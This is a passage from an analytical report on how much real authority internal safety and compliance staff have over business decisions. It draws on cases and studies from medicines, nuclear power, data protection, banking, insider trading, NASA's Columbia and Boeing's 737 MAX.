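A defender of these teams can explain away any record that shows no interventions by claiming that managers had already dropped their bad ideas. That claim can be tested if the company keeps records from before the final decision.

| Record | What real restraint would look like | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn proposals | Managers drop risky heaters soon after a first talk with the safety lead | Sales forecasts fell |
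| Conditional approvals | She demands costly changes, and the division makes them before launch | The conditions are standard wording that nobody checks |
| Design changes after review | Dated drawings show a new thermostat after the engineer's comments | The designers had already planned to change it |

The timing of proposals helps to separate these explanations. If managers hold back because they expect a refusal, they should submit risky proposals more often after the chief executive overrides a refusal, and less often after a refusal stands. Researchers can also compare similar companies with and without a required approval, as they have done with lawyers who approve executives' trades in their own company's shares. A company that keeps only signed approvals can't make either comparison, so it has little evidence for its claim that its safety team is influential.

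Design changes are also the best evidence that a reviewer has influence, but they can mislead if she has come to think like the people she reviews. After two years of meetings with the heater division, the engineer may care about the November launch as much as its staff do. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the division is more willing to share information with her when her aims are closer to its own, and this increases her real authority. But if her aims become the same as the division's, that authority no longer protects customers. She may also be reluctant to find fault with a thermostat she helped choose.

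The company could check for this by giving some of her files, without her conclusions, to a reviewer from another division. If the reviewer objects much more often than she does, she may have grown too close to the team, although part of the difference may be because she knows more about heaters.

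## The view that internal authority holds only when law backs it

The heater company could ask another division to recheck the engineer's files, then end those checks the first time they delayed a launch. A chief executive who gives a safety team power can usually take it back. Supporters of a third view therefore think an internal officer can reliably refuse a superior only with legal backing. They say the law has to name the officer or the job, protect whoever holds it, and punish a company that bypasses that person.

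Much of the theory comes from the Australian legal scholar Christine Parker. In *The Open Corporation*, Parker (2002) examined when self-regulation by companies is likely to work, in areas from consumer protection to sexual harassment. She argued that lawmakers and regulators should concentrate much more on "meta-regulating", or regulating how companies regulate themselves. An ordinary product law might limit how hot the heater company's casing can get. A meta-regulating law would require the company to employ a qualified engineer and give her certain decisions, and inspectors would check that she really makes them.

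Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, adds that companies have several motives for complying and that many people besides regulators help define compliance. On this account, the law can strengthen the position of staff who already want to obey it and doesn't have to create that motive.

The law strengthens internal authority partly by making it more expensive to overrule. Suppose that shipping the heater on 1 November instead of in January is worth $2 million. Without a law, the chief executive faces only an awkward meeting for overruling the engineer. A $10 million fine with a 10% chance of detection adds an expected cost of $1 million, so shipping early is still profitable. But if no shop may stock a heater without the engineer's certificate, the chance of detection might be 90% and the expected fine $9 million. The law's deterrent effect therefore depends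 heavily on how easily an outsider can see that the company overruled her.

### A signature for every batch of medicine

European Union law comes close to that arrangement for medicines. Every manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person, someone with a relevant scientific education and practical experience. Under Article 51 of the EU's medicines directive, this person must certify each batch in a register before the company releases it for sale. According to GMP-Verlag's *What are the responsibilities of the Qualified Person*, the person certifies that the batch complies with national law, the terms on which regulators authorised the medicine, and good manufacturing practice, the quality rules for drug factories.

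Suppose a factory makes 200,000 tablets that should contain between 95% and 105% of the stated dose, and the laboratory measures 93%. The Qualified Person does not certify the batch in the register. Neither the managing director nor the board can then lawfully sell the tablets, however badly the company needs the revenue. If they sell them anyway, the company risks losing its manufacturing licence and facing whatever penalty national law sets. An inspector can discover the sale by comparing the sales records with the register.

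This legally protected veto is the strongest form of internal authority, but the person who holds it has less protection. The directive does not specifically prohibit dismissing a Qualified Person. A company could replace one who refuses too often, or take the batch to another on its staff. The batch would still need that second person's signature, and national authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who neglects the job, so a careful colleague has good reason to refuse as well.

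Pressure is more likely to fall on borderline judgements. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the detailed guidance on certification, lets a Qualified Person certify a batch after an unexpected deviation in the manufacturing process if the product still meets its registered specifications and somebody has assessed the effects. Someone has to decide whether that assessment is good enough, much as a bank reviewer has to decide whether a name on a payment is a true match.

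Qualified Persons also depend heavily on other people's work. According to *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force*, they must personally ensure a few things, but may delegate the activities behind 21 further responsibilities and rely on the company's quality systems. They need "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". A Qualified Person in Dublin who certifies tablets from a factory in India may never have met the people who ran the tests, and could miss a false laboratory record.

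The signature is also narrow in scope. A Qualified Person checks whether a batch matches an approved medicine, so if the approved formula causes heart attacks, every properly made batch will still pass. The post gives no power to stop misleading advertisements or an unwise marketing campaign. The same kind of signature on the heaters would confirm that all 50,000 matched the approved drawings, even if the drawings specified a bad thermostat.

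### Independence from cost and schedule

American nuclear law protects the quality assurance function rather than a named person. Quality assurance staff check that safety equipment is designed, built and maintained correctly. The first criterion of Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations requires them to have enough authority and organisational freedom to identify problems, recommend or provide solutions, and verify that those solutions are carried out. They must report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". A copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, checked for updates on 26 August 2026, still has this wording.

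Suppose a quality inspector finds a crack in a new safety valve while the plant is shut for refuelling, and each extra day costs $1 million. Appendix B requires the company to prevent faulty parts from being installed or used by mistake. An industry standard, quoted in training material from EFCOG, a group of contractors at US Energy Department sites, goes further. It says quality staff must be able to ensure that the part's installation and use are restricted until the company has dealt with the fault properly, so the inspector doesn't have to persuade anyone before the work stops.

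However, the company can overrule the inspector. Appendix B allows it to reject, repair, rework or accept a faulty part, as long as it follows documented procedures. An executive senior to both the inspector and the maintenance manager could back an engineering analysis that concludes the cracked valve is safe. This puts the inspector on the sign-off rung. To overrule the inspector, the company must write a justification that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can later read. If the justification is false or the company skips the procedure, the NRC can fine the company or order the reactor to stay shut.

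The law makes it harder for a company to retaliate against safety and compliance staff or dismantle their team. One rule forbids nuclear employers from punishing staff who raise safety concerns. NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance* explains that a plant's operator must also control changes to its quality programme and get the NRC's approval before weakening the programme's commitments.

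Appendix B applies to activities that affect safety-related equipment, so its protections don't cover every risky business decision. It also doesn't give quality staff the right to shut down a running reactor. The plant's operators and managers make that decision, or the NRC does if they will not act.

### A protected officer who can only advise

European privacy law does roughly the reverse of medicines law, since it protects the data protection officer's job but gives the officer no veto. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public bodies, and companies whose main business involves large-scale monitoring or sensitive data, to appoint such an officer. Some of these officers now have AI duties too. Article 38 requires the organisation to involve the officer early in every personal data issue, provide enough resources, and let the officer report directly to top management.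 Nobody may instruct the officer on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it.

An insurer might want to buy its customers' location data and use it to set car premiums. Suppose its data protection officer concludes that the customers never validly agreed to this. Article 38 of the GDPR entitles her to see the plan in good time, reach that conclusion without interference and report it to top management. The chief executive can still buy the data. Her authority is therefore on the second rung of the ladder, mandatory consultation, although she is unusually hard to remove.

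The insurer faces no penalty for ignoring her alone. But if she is right about the law, it faces a fine for misusing the data, and her written advice will make it hard to plead ignorance. She cannot block the use of the data herself, but she can consult the national data protection authority, which has the power to ban it.

Mistreating a data protection officer is a separate offence. The maximum fine is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) by the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together. An insurer with €3 billion in turnover could be fined up to €60 million. But some countries do not allow their authorities to fine public bodies, so a ministry there can break the same rule without risking a fine.

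The protection against dismissal is also limited, because Article 38 covers only dismissal for doing the job, and an employer can usually find another reason. Germany closes part of this gap. When the law requires an employer to appoint an officer, the employer can dismiss that officer only for a serious cause, whatever the employer's complaint is about. The EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2022 that a country may have such a rule, provided it does not protect officers who can no longer do the job properly.

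### Promises under different levels of scrutiny

If bypassing a safety or compliance officer hurts a company only when it gets caught, companies should keep their promises better where inspectors watch them closely. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested this on a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to self-policing under an Environmental Protection Agency policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel examined which of these facilities then improved their compliance practices and results.

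Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators heavily monitored them and their competitors, which fits the third view well. Managers who expect an inspection have a reason to let environmental staff do what the company promised, and they worry less about rivals who save money by cheating.

But facilities were more likely to follow through on a commitment if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Managers who sign up to placate a regulator may think that signing is enough. The finding counts against the view that a law can make a reluctant company respect its safety staff simply by ordering it to.

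Facilities with bad compliance records were also significantly less likely to keep their promises to police themselves, so self-policing worked worst where regulators most needed improvement. Short and Toffel conclude that self-policing can build on a company's existing wish to comply but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

This evidence bears only indirectly on authority, because it covers what facilities did and not whether their environmental managers won internal arguments. Regulators also choose where to inspect, and the factories they watch closely may differ in other ways, such as size or public attention. Still, the comparison is more informative than a list of laws, because it can show the same kind of promise succeeding in one place and failing in another.

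### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, operated under both a strong law and a full-time regulator. On 5 March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle there happened to find a cavity in the reactor vessel head, the steel lid over the nuclear fuel. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* puts its area at 20 to 30 square inches. The cavity went through all 6.63 inches of carbon steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the reactor's pressure, which it was not designed to do. The NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) ranks the incident among the most serious nuclear safety events in American history.

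Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked nozzles and eaten away the steel. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry and the NRC had considered this kind of damage in 1993 and judged it unlikely, because they expected somebody to notice a leak long before it did serious harm. During the 2000 refuelling outage, the NRC's inspector at the plant was shown a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid.

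Appendix B was little help against an error that the regulator also made. Even a quality inspector who is completely independent of cost and schedule has to recognise a fault before stopping work. By the five tests, the written power existed, but information was the weak point.

The NRC also hesitated to order a shutdown, the one decision that quality staff could not make. In 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, it wanted the nozzles at the most vulnerable reactors inspected by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, preferred to wait for a refuelling outage planned for the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant, then accepted a compromise date of 16 February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had done so largely to limit the owner's costs. So the regulator was exposed to the same financial pressure that Appendix B is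 supposed to keep away from quality staff.

FirstEnergy had also misinformed the NRC. In a 2006 settlement, its nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove employees had knowingly made false statements while trying to persuade the NRC that the plant could safely keep running. This went further than withholding information, which is what Aghion and Tirole's model predicts inside companies.

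The punishment was severe once the damage was visible. NRC (2002) told the company in a letter that it needed the agency's approval to restart the plant, which stayed shut for about two years. The NRC's task force also examined the agency's own failings and made 51 recommendations to it. Senior managers endorsed all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

A supporter of the third view could reply that the law was sound and the regulator failed to enforce it. That is a fair reading of the winter of 2001–02, but supporters could explain away almost any failure this way unless someone specifies in advance how much enforcement should be enough. The NRC was already one of the more intrusive regulators in American industry, with inspectors stationed permanently at the plant.

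### What European privacy regulators found

Data protection officers allow a broader test of this view, because hundreds of thousands of organisations have one. In 2023, 25 authorities investigated the officers' position and collected 17,490 completed questionnaires, 15,108 from organisations and only 2,382 from officers. The EDPB warns that organisations may have described their compliance more favourably than their officers would have.

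Judging by these answers, employers mostly respected the direct protections. In the median country, about 14% of respondents reported that their officer received instructions on how to do the job, which Article 38 forbids, although the share exceeded 20% in eight countries. The share reporting that an officer had been dismissed or otherwise penalized for doing the job ranged from zero to 4.35% across countries. This low figure is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because an employer that can ignore its officer's advice has little need to dismiss the officer.

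Resources varied widely between sectors. On average, 91% of respondents thought the officer's resources were sufficient where authorities surveyed only private organisations, compared with 66% where they surveyed only public bodies. Public-sector officers were less likely than private-sector officers to have a deputy (36.4% against 56.3%) or a budget (26.6% against 56.8%). Officers themselves were less positive in a separate 2024 survey by CEDPO, a confederation of European data protection associations: 55% said they needed more resources, 42% worked with no support staff, and only 24% had a budget they could manage themselves.

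The larger European review shows a similar difference between what organisations and officers reported. These are averages of the national results:

| Answer | Organisations | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| The officer is involved in data protection issues 100% of the time | 27.9% | 20.8% |
| The officer always has enough information | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| The organisation follows the officer's opinions very well | 60.7% | 47.3% |

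Most authorities questioned either organisations or officers, but not both, so part of the gap between their answers may reflect differences between countries. Even the involvement that organisations reported falls short of Article 38, which requires them to involve the officer in all data protection issues.

Up to 15 authorities reported data protection officers with likely conflicts of interest or other risks to their independence. In seven countries, more than 20% of respondents said the officer belonged to the organisation's highest management. In the median country, 17% reported that the officer took part in decisions about how to use personal data, and about a third reported that the officer drafted or carried out the risk assessments on which the officer is supposed to give independent advice. A finance director who is also the data protection officer may have to criticise a customer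 database he chose. The Court of Justice held in February 2023 that a conflict may exist when an officer's other role involves deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data.

In the median country, only about 35% of respondents said their organisation always recorded its reasons for rejecting the officer's advice. Without a record, an authority that investigates later will struggle to tell whether managers considered the advice and disagreed, or never read it. Having to write down the reasons is also one of the few burdens this design could place on an organisation that overrides the officer.

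The authorities disagreed about how serious these problems were. Ten thought their national results were positive or satisfactory overall, while four considered awareness and compliance low or insufficient. Enforcement had been limited. Before the review, ten of the 25 authorities had taken action over the rules on data protection officers. Between April 2020 and August 2023, Belgium's authority, one of the more active, issued eight decisions that dealt with the officer's role. The Dutch authority had never issued a decision on that subject alone, and had mostly treated an officer's poor position as an aggravating factor when it fined an organisation for something else.

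## Do stronger compliance teams reduce wrongdoing?

The European review measured how organisations treat their data protection officers, which is easier to measure than whether that treatment makes data safer. A few researchers have tried to measure whether compliance work reduces wrongdoing. Some studied teams with more power, such as lawyers who must approve executives' share trades, while others studied general programmes of codes, training and hotlines.

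### Why the comparisons can mislead

Cautious companies tend to choose strong compliance teams, so a team can look effective even if it does nothing. Suppose 100 cautious companies commit two violations each a year and 100 aggressive ones commit six, whatever their compliance staff do. If 80 of the cautious companies and 20 of the aggressive ones have strong teams, companies with strong teams average 2.8 violations and the rest average 5.2. A researcher who can't tell which companies are cautious would credit the teams with a 46% reduction. Selection bias can also make a good team look useless, because companies in dangerous businesses have more reason to hire strong teams.

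Detection bias arises because a better team also finds more violations. Suppose the heater company's factory workers break electrical safety rules 100 times a year, and the company then hires a stronger safety team:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Actual violations | 100 | 60 |
| Share that the company detects | 20% | 50% |
| Recorded violations | 20 | 30 |

Suppose a stronger compliance team reduces actual violations from 100 to 60, but recorded violations rise from 20 to 30 because the team now detects half of them instead of a fifth. With 60 actual violations, the record looks worse than before whenever the team detects more than a third of them. A safety lead whose bonus depends on keeping the recorded number low would have an incentive to cancel some inspections.

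A large number of complaints can therefore be a good sign. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* reports that companies with more internal whistleblowing reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. But employees may report more at companies that are better run in other ways, so the selection problem applies here too.

Researchers can largely avoid detection bias by measuring something that the compliance team doesn't record, such as share prices. Selection bias is harder to deal with. To reduce it, researchers usually compare similar companies, or follow the same company as its team gets stronger or weaker.

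### Share trades that need a lawyer's approval

The best evidence for an approval right comes from a narrow area, the trades that directors and senior executives make in their own company's shares. American law forbids them to trade on important information that the public doesn't have. Most companies add their own rules, such as a ban on trading around the release of results. Many also require the general counsel, the company's top lawyer, to approve each trade.

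*Corporate Governance and the Information Content of Insider Trades* (Jagolinzer, Larcker and Taylor, 2011) compared companies whose written policies required this approval with companies whose policies did not. About 80% required it. A 2008 draft used the policies of 260 American companies, according to Law Department Management Blog's *General counsel make a difference in corporate governance, specifically insider trading*.

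When insiders did not need the general counsel's approval to trade, they gained 0.03% a day after a trade, beyond what the risk of the shares would explain. When they needed approval, they lost 0.01% a day by the same measure. The difference comes to 7.2% over 180 days, or $36,000 on a $500,000 trade. Trades predicted unexpectedly good or bad earnings only if the general counsel had not approved them, which suggests that approval kept out trades based on inside knowledge.

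The restricted windows had little effect on their own. About 24% of trades took place inside one, and these gained 0.06% a day, more than trades outside. Trades inside a window lost 0.01% a day when the general counsel had approved them. So a written ban seems to have worked only where a specific person had to approve each trade.

Selection is a less convincing explanation here than in most of this research. Companies whose insiders knew much more than the public were more likely to require approval, and that knowledge should have made their insiders' trades more profitable. The difference remained when Jagolinzer and colleagues matched companies on this information advantage. Insider profits at companies that required approval also hadn't been lower in earlier periods.

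The results don't show how the approval requirement worked. General counsel may have refused many trades, or executives may have stopped asking. Companies that added the requirement may also have improved their training or monitoring. Profitable trades are only indirect evidence of lawbreaking, since an executive can profit from understanding the business well without having inside information.

The main limitation for this report's question is that refusing a trade barely affects the company. The executive loses some money or waits a few weeks, while sales and launches go ahead as planned. Unlike the heater engineer, the general counsel can also cite a law when refusing.

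Approval rules are now so common that the comparison would be hard to repeat. According to the Society for Corporate Governance (2025), 95% of insider trading policies require advance clearance, mostly for directors and senior officers, and 71% require approval before an insider sets up a trading plan.

Newer research examines these plans. Under Rule 10b5-1, insiders who arrange trades before learning anything confidential have a defence against insider-trading charges if they learn confidential information later. Some insiders appeared to abuse this by setting up plans shortly before bad news. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, introduced changes including a waiting period before trading under a new plan can begin. Kim, Kim and Rajgopal (2026) found that trades soon after a plan's adoption then fell substantially, and that sales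 under plans became less predictive of falls in the share price.

Honigsberg and Jackson (2026), in *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform*, accept that opportunistic trading fell but doubt that the new rule caused the whole decline. Law firms had been urging companies to tighten their approval procedures and trading policies since 2020, so some of the improvement may have come from company lawyers with more power or better procedures. The evidence for this is mostly the law firms' advice, which doesn't show whether companies followed it.

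Company policies can also help to create legal duties. An executive at the drug company Medivation allegedly learned that Medivation was about to be bought, then bought shares in a similar company. The SEC's case and the judge's decision to let it proceed both relied partly on Medivation's policy against using confidential information for personal trading. A general counsel who enforces such a policy may therefore have more legal support than the statutes alone suggest.

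### Risk officers in the 2008 crisis

Banks offer a test with much more money at stake. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank groups that held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored each bank's risk function on six things:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
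- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had financial experience
- whether that committee met more often than average

A statistical method combined these into one index. The main outcome was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7% from 1995 to 2010.

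Banks with stronger risk functions in 2005 and 2006 did better in the financial crisis. A bank one standard deviation higher on an index of risk function strength, a substantial but ordinary difference, had about 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. It also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against applying the crisis figures to normal years.

Over the longer period, Ellul and Yerramilli found that the same difference on the index went with 5.4% lower tail risk when they compared different banks, and 13.2% lower when they followed each bank over time. The larger figure would reduce an average fall of 4.7% on the worst days to about 4.1%. It is also more persuasive, because following each bank removes the effect of any lasting culture of caution. A bank could still become more cautious after a scare, cutting its risks and promoting its risk officer in the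 same year. Ellul and Yerramilli think this happens and is very hard to separate from the risk officer's effect, though further tests suggested that it couldn't explain the whole relationship.

Their own results make selection a serious concern. The banks with the worst tail risk in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions over the following decade, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. Some banks seem to have kept both their appetite for risk and their weak controls.

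The study also leaves unclear what the risk officers prevented. Banks with stronger risk functions appeared to hold fewer of the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but this result was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted more fully for bank size. The study would be much stronger evidence that risk officers restrained banks if it showed that they kept banks from holding those securities.

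Having a chief risk officer was clearly not enough. Only 40% of the banks had one in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, including those that performed badly. The index mostly measures status and attention from the board. It doesn't measure whether the officer could formally block a trade, so it may reflect what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

### Who the risk officer reports to

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, tested whether banks did better when the risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive. They collected data on 372 American banks, but could determine whom the risk officer reported to at only 85 of the larger ones.

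From July 2007 to December 2008, share returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks whose risk officer reported to the board, and about 28 points lower at banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive, than at banks similar in size, capital and other characteristics. If $100 of shares in an ordinary bank fell to $74, the average for the banks studied, the same investment would have ended at about $98 in a bank whose risk officer reported to the board and $46 in one whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. Return on equity showed the same pattern.

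These differences are almost too large to believe, and they come from very few banks. Seven risk officers reported to the board and six to the chief executive, so one unusual bank could greatly change the result for either group. Aebi and colleagues also say they had no valid way to correct for unobserved differences between banks. For example, a board that asks to hear directly from its risk officer may already be more careful about lending.

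The finding is harder to interpret because, in the full sample, banks with more independent directors tended to have worse returns. Aebi and colleagues suggest that before the crisis, boards had pushed banks to take risks that shareholders liked. A direct line to the board is therefore presumably useful only when the directors want to limit risk.

In the same data, banks with a risk officer on the executive board had no better share returns than other banks. Having a risk committee was associated with worse returns, although banks whose committees met more often did better. In the main estimates, a bank with a committee was predicted to do better than a bank without one only if the committee met more than six times a year. The average committee met about four times.

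Both bank studies measure losses, and most of the lending behind those losses was legal. They bear on whether a risk function can restrain profitable activity, which is close to this report's question, but they don't measure compliance with the law. Aebi and colleagues add that stronger risk governance may reduce a bank's performance in normal years. If so, shareholders may see the benefit of a strong risk officer only once a decade.

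### Codes, training and hotlines

The evidence on general programmes is less encouraging. In *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality*, McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers (2002) compared large American companies' ethics programmes with their federal workplace safety violations. Companies with more developed programmes did not have fewer violations. Krawiec cites this study for its finding about wilful and repeated violations. Of the other factors the researchers controlled for, only declining profits were clearly associated with more violations.

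Government inspectors recorded the violations, but the outcome is still open to detection bias because workers who have learned the safety rules may be quicker to call an inspector. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether ethics programmes prevent accidents, but it gives companies no reason to assume that they do.

Parker and Nielsen (2009), in *Corporate Compliance Systems*, surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about competition and consumer law. Formal compliance systems were associated with somewhat better management of compliance in practice, but managers' values also mattered. The businesses were describing themselves, so respondents who were proud of their systems may have overstated how well they worked.

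Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, tested one part of compliance programmes directly by contacting companies' hotlines. He randomly selected 250 of 685 large and medium-sized American companies and wrote four fictitious inquiries, about manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. Each asked for advice on a situation that might become misconduct, so that the company had a reason to answer. He sent the inquiries online in random order over two months and allowed two weeks for a reply.

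*Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) reports that a fifth of the companies had obstacles such as disconnected phone lines, bouncing emails or links to the wrong website. About 10% did not respond in time. Most companies did answer, which a purely cosmetic programme would not need to do, though the dead phone lines give sceptics some support.

In the 2018 version, however, 13% of companies discouraged anonymous reports, and companies with recent violations or predicted weaknesses in their internal controls were more likely to do so. When asked about a possible bribe, companies with predicted weaknesses were also more likely to give the employee permission without asking for more information.

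A company can reply promptly to a hotline report without investigating it. Soltes quotes an audit manager at ADT, a security systems company whose hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year. Before 2014, nobody had adequately investigated the allegations that contained enough information to act on. One scheme prompted more than seven calls over two years and cost the company over $100,000. The manager thought the loss might have been only $7,000 if someone had investigated the first call. The hotline test could not detect such failures because Soltes sent no further information after his first message.

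Employment data allow a more direct comparison between running programmes and making particular people responsible. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) followed 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 to see whether the share of white women, Black women and Black men in management rose after employers adopted various diversity measures. Training and diversity evaluations for managers were the least effective. Assigning responsibility through diversity staff, committees or affirmative action plans produced the broadest gains, and training worked better at employers that had done this.

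This is in tension with the view of Krieger and colleagues that companies give their equal employment staff no real authority. Some of those staff evidently achieved something, although the employers that appointed them may also have become more committed to diversity at about the same time. The outcome measured was the make-up of management, which can become more diverse without any fall in unlawful discrimination. The staff also did not necessarily have the power to block a hiring decision.

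### Is an approval right better than a programme?

The evidence is stronger for a specific approval right than for a general programme, mainly because of research on insider trades. Jagolinzer and colleagues compared a written rule with and without a person who had to approve each trade, and the rule seemed to work only when approval was required. There is no comparable evidence for codes of conduct or ethics training. Similarly, in the diversity research, naming a responsible person did more than training managers.

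But the comparison is somewhat unfair to general programmes. Researchers judged the approval right by share prices, which a company lawyer can't easily distort. They judged ethics programmes partly by recorded violations, which can rise when a programme works. An approval right also covers a single decision, so its effect is easier to find. A code of conduct might prevent a little misconduct in many areas without making a visible difference in any of them.

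The insider trading result also doesn't show that a company would respect a refusal that cost it $2 million in heater sales. The bank studies involve larger sums, but they measure the risk officer's standing and reporting line, not what happened when the officer said no.

The heater company could run a better test by requiring the safety lead's signature in half of its divisions, chosen at random, and extending the rule to the others two years later. It would compare the two groups using fires and injuries reported by fire services and hospitals, because a safety team with more authority would probably log more defects. It would also need to record every refusal and override, since requiring a signature is a different treatment when the chief executive routinely overrules refusals than when they stand.

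## Four cases in which internal objections threatened revenue or schedule

The most detailed accounts of internal objections come from inquiries into disasters. An accident board investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, a US House committee investigated Boeing's 737 MAX, and a law firm investigated how the bank Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion on one client. The evidence on scam advertising at Meta comes from internal documents that journalists obtained. Each account below covers who saw the problem, what power they had, who overrode or ignored them, and what changed afterwards.

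### The foam that hit Columbia

NASA launched the space shuttle Columbia on 16 January 2003. Just over a minute into the flight, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The damaged wing failed as the shuttle returned to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

Three months before Columbia's last flight, foam from the same part of the tank struck a booster on another shuttle, and NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the foam loss as an "in-flight anomaly". NASA would then have had to fix the problem, or prove that it was not dangerous, before the next launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), shuttle managers had given that label to every earlier loss of this kind that they knew about. This time they rejected the recommendation and asked for a study, whose deadline slipped until after the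 next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's. The board thought the schedule had influenced the managers, who were trying to meet a launch date for a new section of the International Space Station.

NASA's headquarters safety office had to sign the certificate of flight readiness before each launch and could have refused. Instead, at the review before the next flight, it presented an estimate that the foam had a 99% chance of staying on. The calculation left out three known losses and counted unphotographed flights as having no loss. The investigators put the true loss rate at about one flight in ten. NASA's head of safety questioned the managers' reasoning at that review, and the participants agreed to call the foam an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue", but the shuttle still flew with the same foam.

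Once Columbia was in orbit, the engineers studying the strike wanted the military to photograph the wing. Mission managers dismissed three requests, each made through a different channel. Rodney Rocha, who co-led the engineers, had asked his superiors whether they could "petition (beg) for outside agency assistance". When NASA's head of safety heard about a possible request, he said he would defer to the shuttle managers. The engineers then had to prove that the wing was in danger without photographs that might have shown the damage.

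The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff were "largely silent" during the mission, and traced this partly to funding. The shuttle programme bought safety services from NASA's space centres and decided how much to buy, so the safety staff depended on the managers they were supposed to check. One safety manager in Houston represented the programme, the space centre and headquarters at once, and had to give an independent assessment of his own work. NASA had told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at "the mere glimmer of a problem", but the safety staff had neither the data nor the independence to challenge the programme.

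NASA already knew about these problems. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and safety staff at the space centres still relied on the programmes for money. Government auditors criticised the funding arrangement in 1990, but NASA kept it.

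The investigators recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Warwick, writing for FlightGlobal, quotes a board member, Stephen Turcotte, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Only the authority would be able to waive technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. The shuttle managers could not then have rejected the photo analysts' recommendation in October 2002, because the authority would have made that decision.

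NASA created independent engineering capacity before shuttles flew again in July 2005. BTW Media reports that an outside task group thought NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations required before that flight. The shuttle then lost a large piece of foam from a different part of the tank. This time NASA stopped flying until it had redesigned the tank. Its response to bad news had changed, but the memory of seven deaths may explain that just as well as the new structure does.

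### Boeing's employees who certify for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers do much of their own certification. Boeing employees known as authorized representatives check on the FAA's behalf that designs and aircraft meet the safety rules. Like the Qualified Persons who certify medicines in Europe, they are paid by the company, but their signatures have legal force.

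Flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) summarises the conclusions of the committee's inquiry, which ended in September 2020. The inquiry blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The majority party's staff wrote the inquiry's report, so it lacks the standing of an independent accident investigation.

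Business Jet Traveler reports that the committee documented several cases in which authorized representatives failed to give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. In 2016 one representative raised concerns inside Boeing but did not take them to the FAA, despite having direct access to the regulator, which few safety staff have. Boeing did not change the design enough to address the concerns.

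Fear of the consequences may explain some of this silence. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a 2016 internal Boeing survey that a whistleblower gave to the committee. Of the representatives who answered, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey measured perceptions, so it doesn't show how often pressure led someone to approve a design that broke the rules. But a representative who is afraid to report pressure also can't be relied on to warn the regulator.

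A representative who did go to the FAA might still have been overruled. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports the committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". After both crashes, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about pressure on the representatives, in June 2019 and March 2020, according to Claims Journal (2020).

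At the end of 2020 Congress made it illegal for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with these employees, and ordered an expert panel to review the system. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the representatives' management, which reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But it found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through pay and the rankings used to decide who is laid off first.

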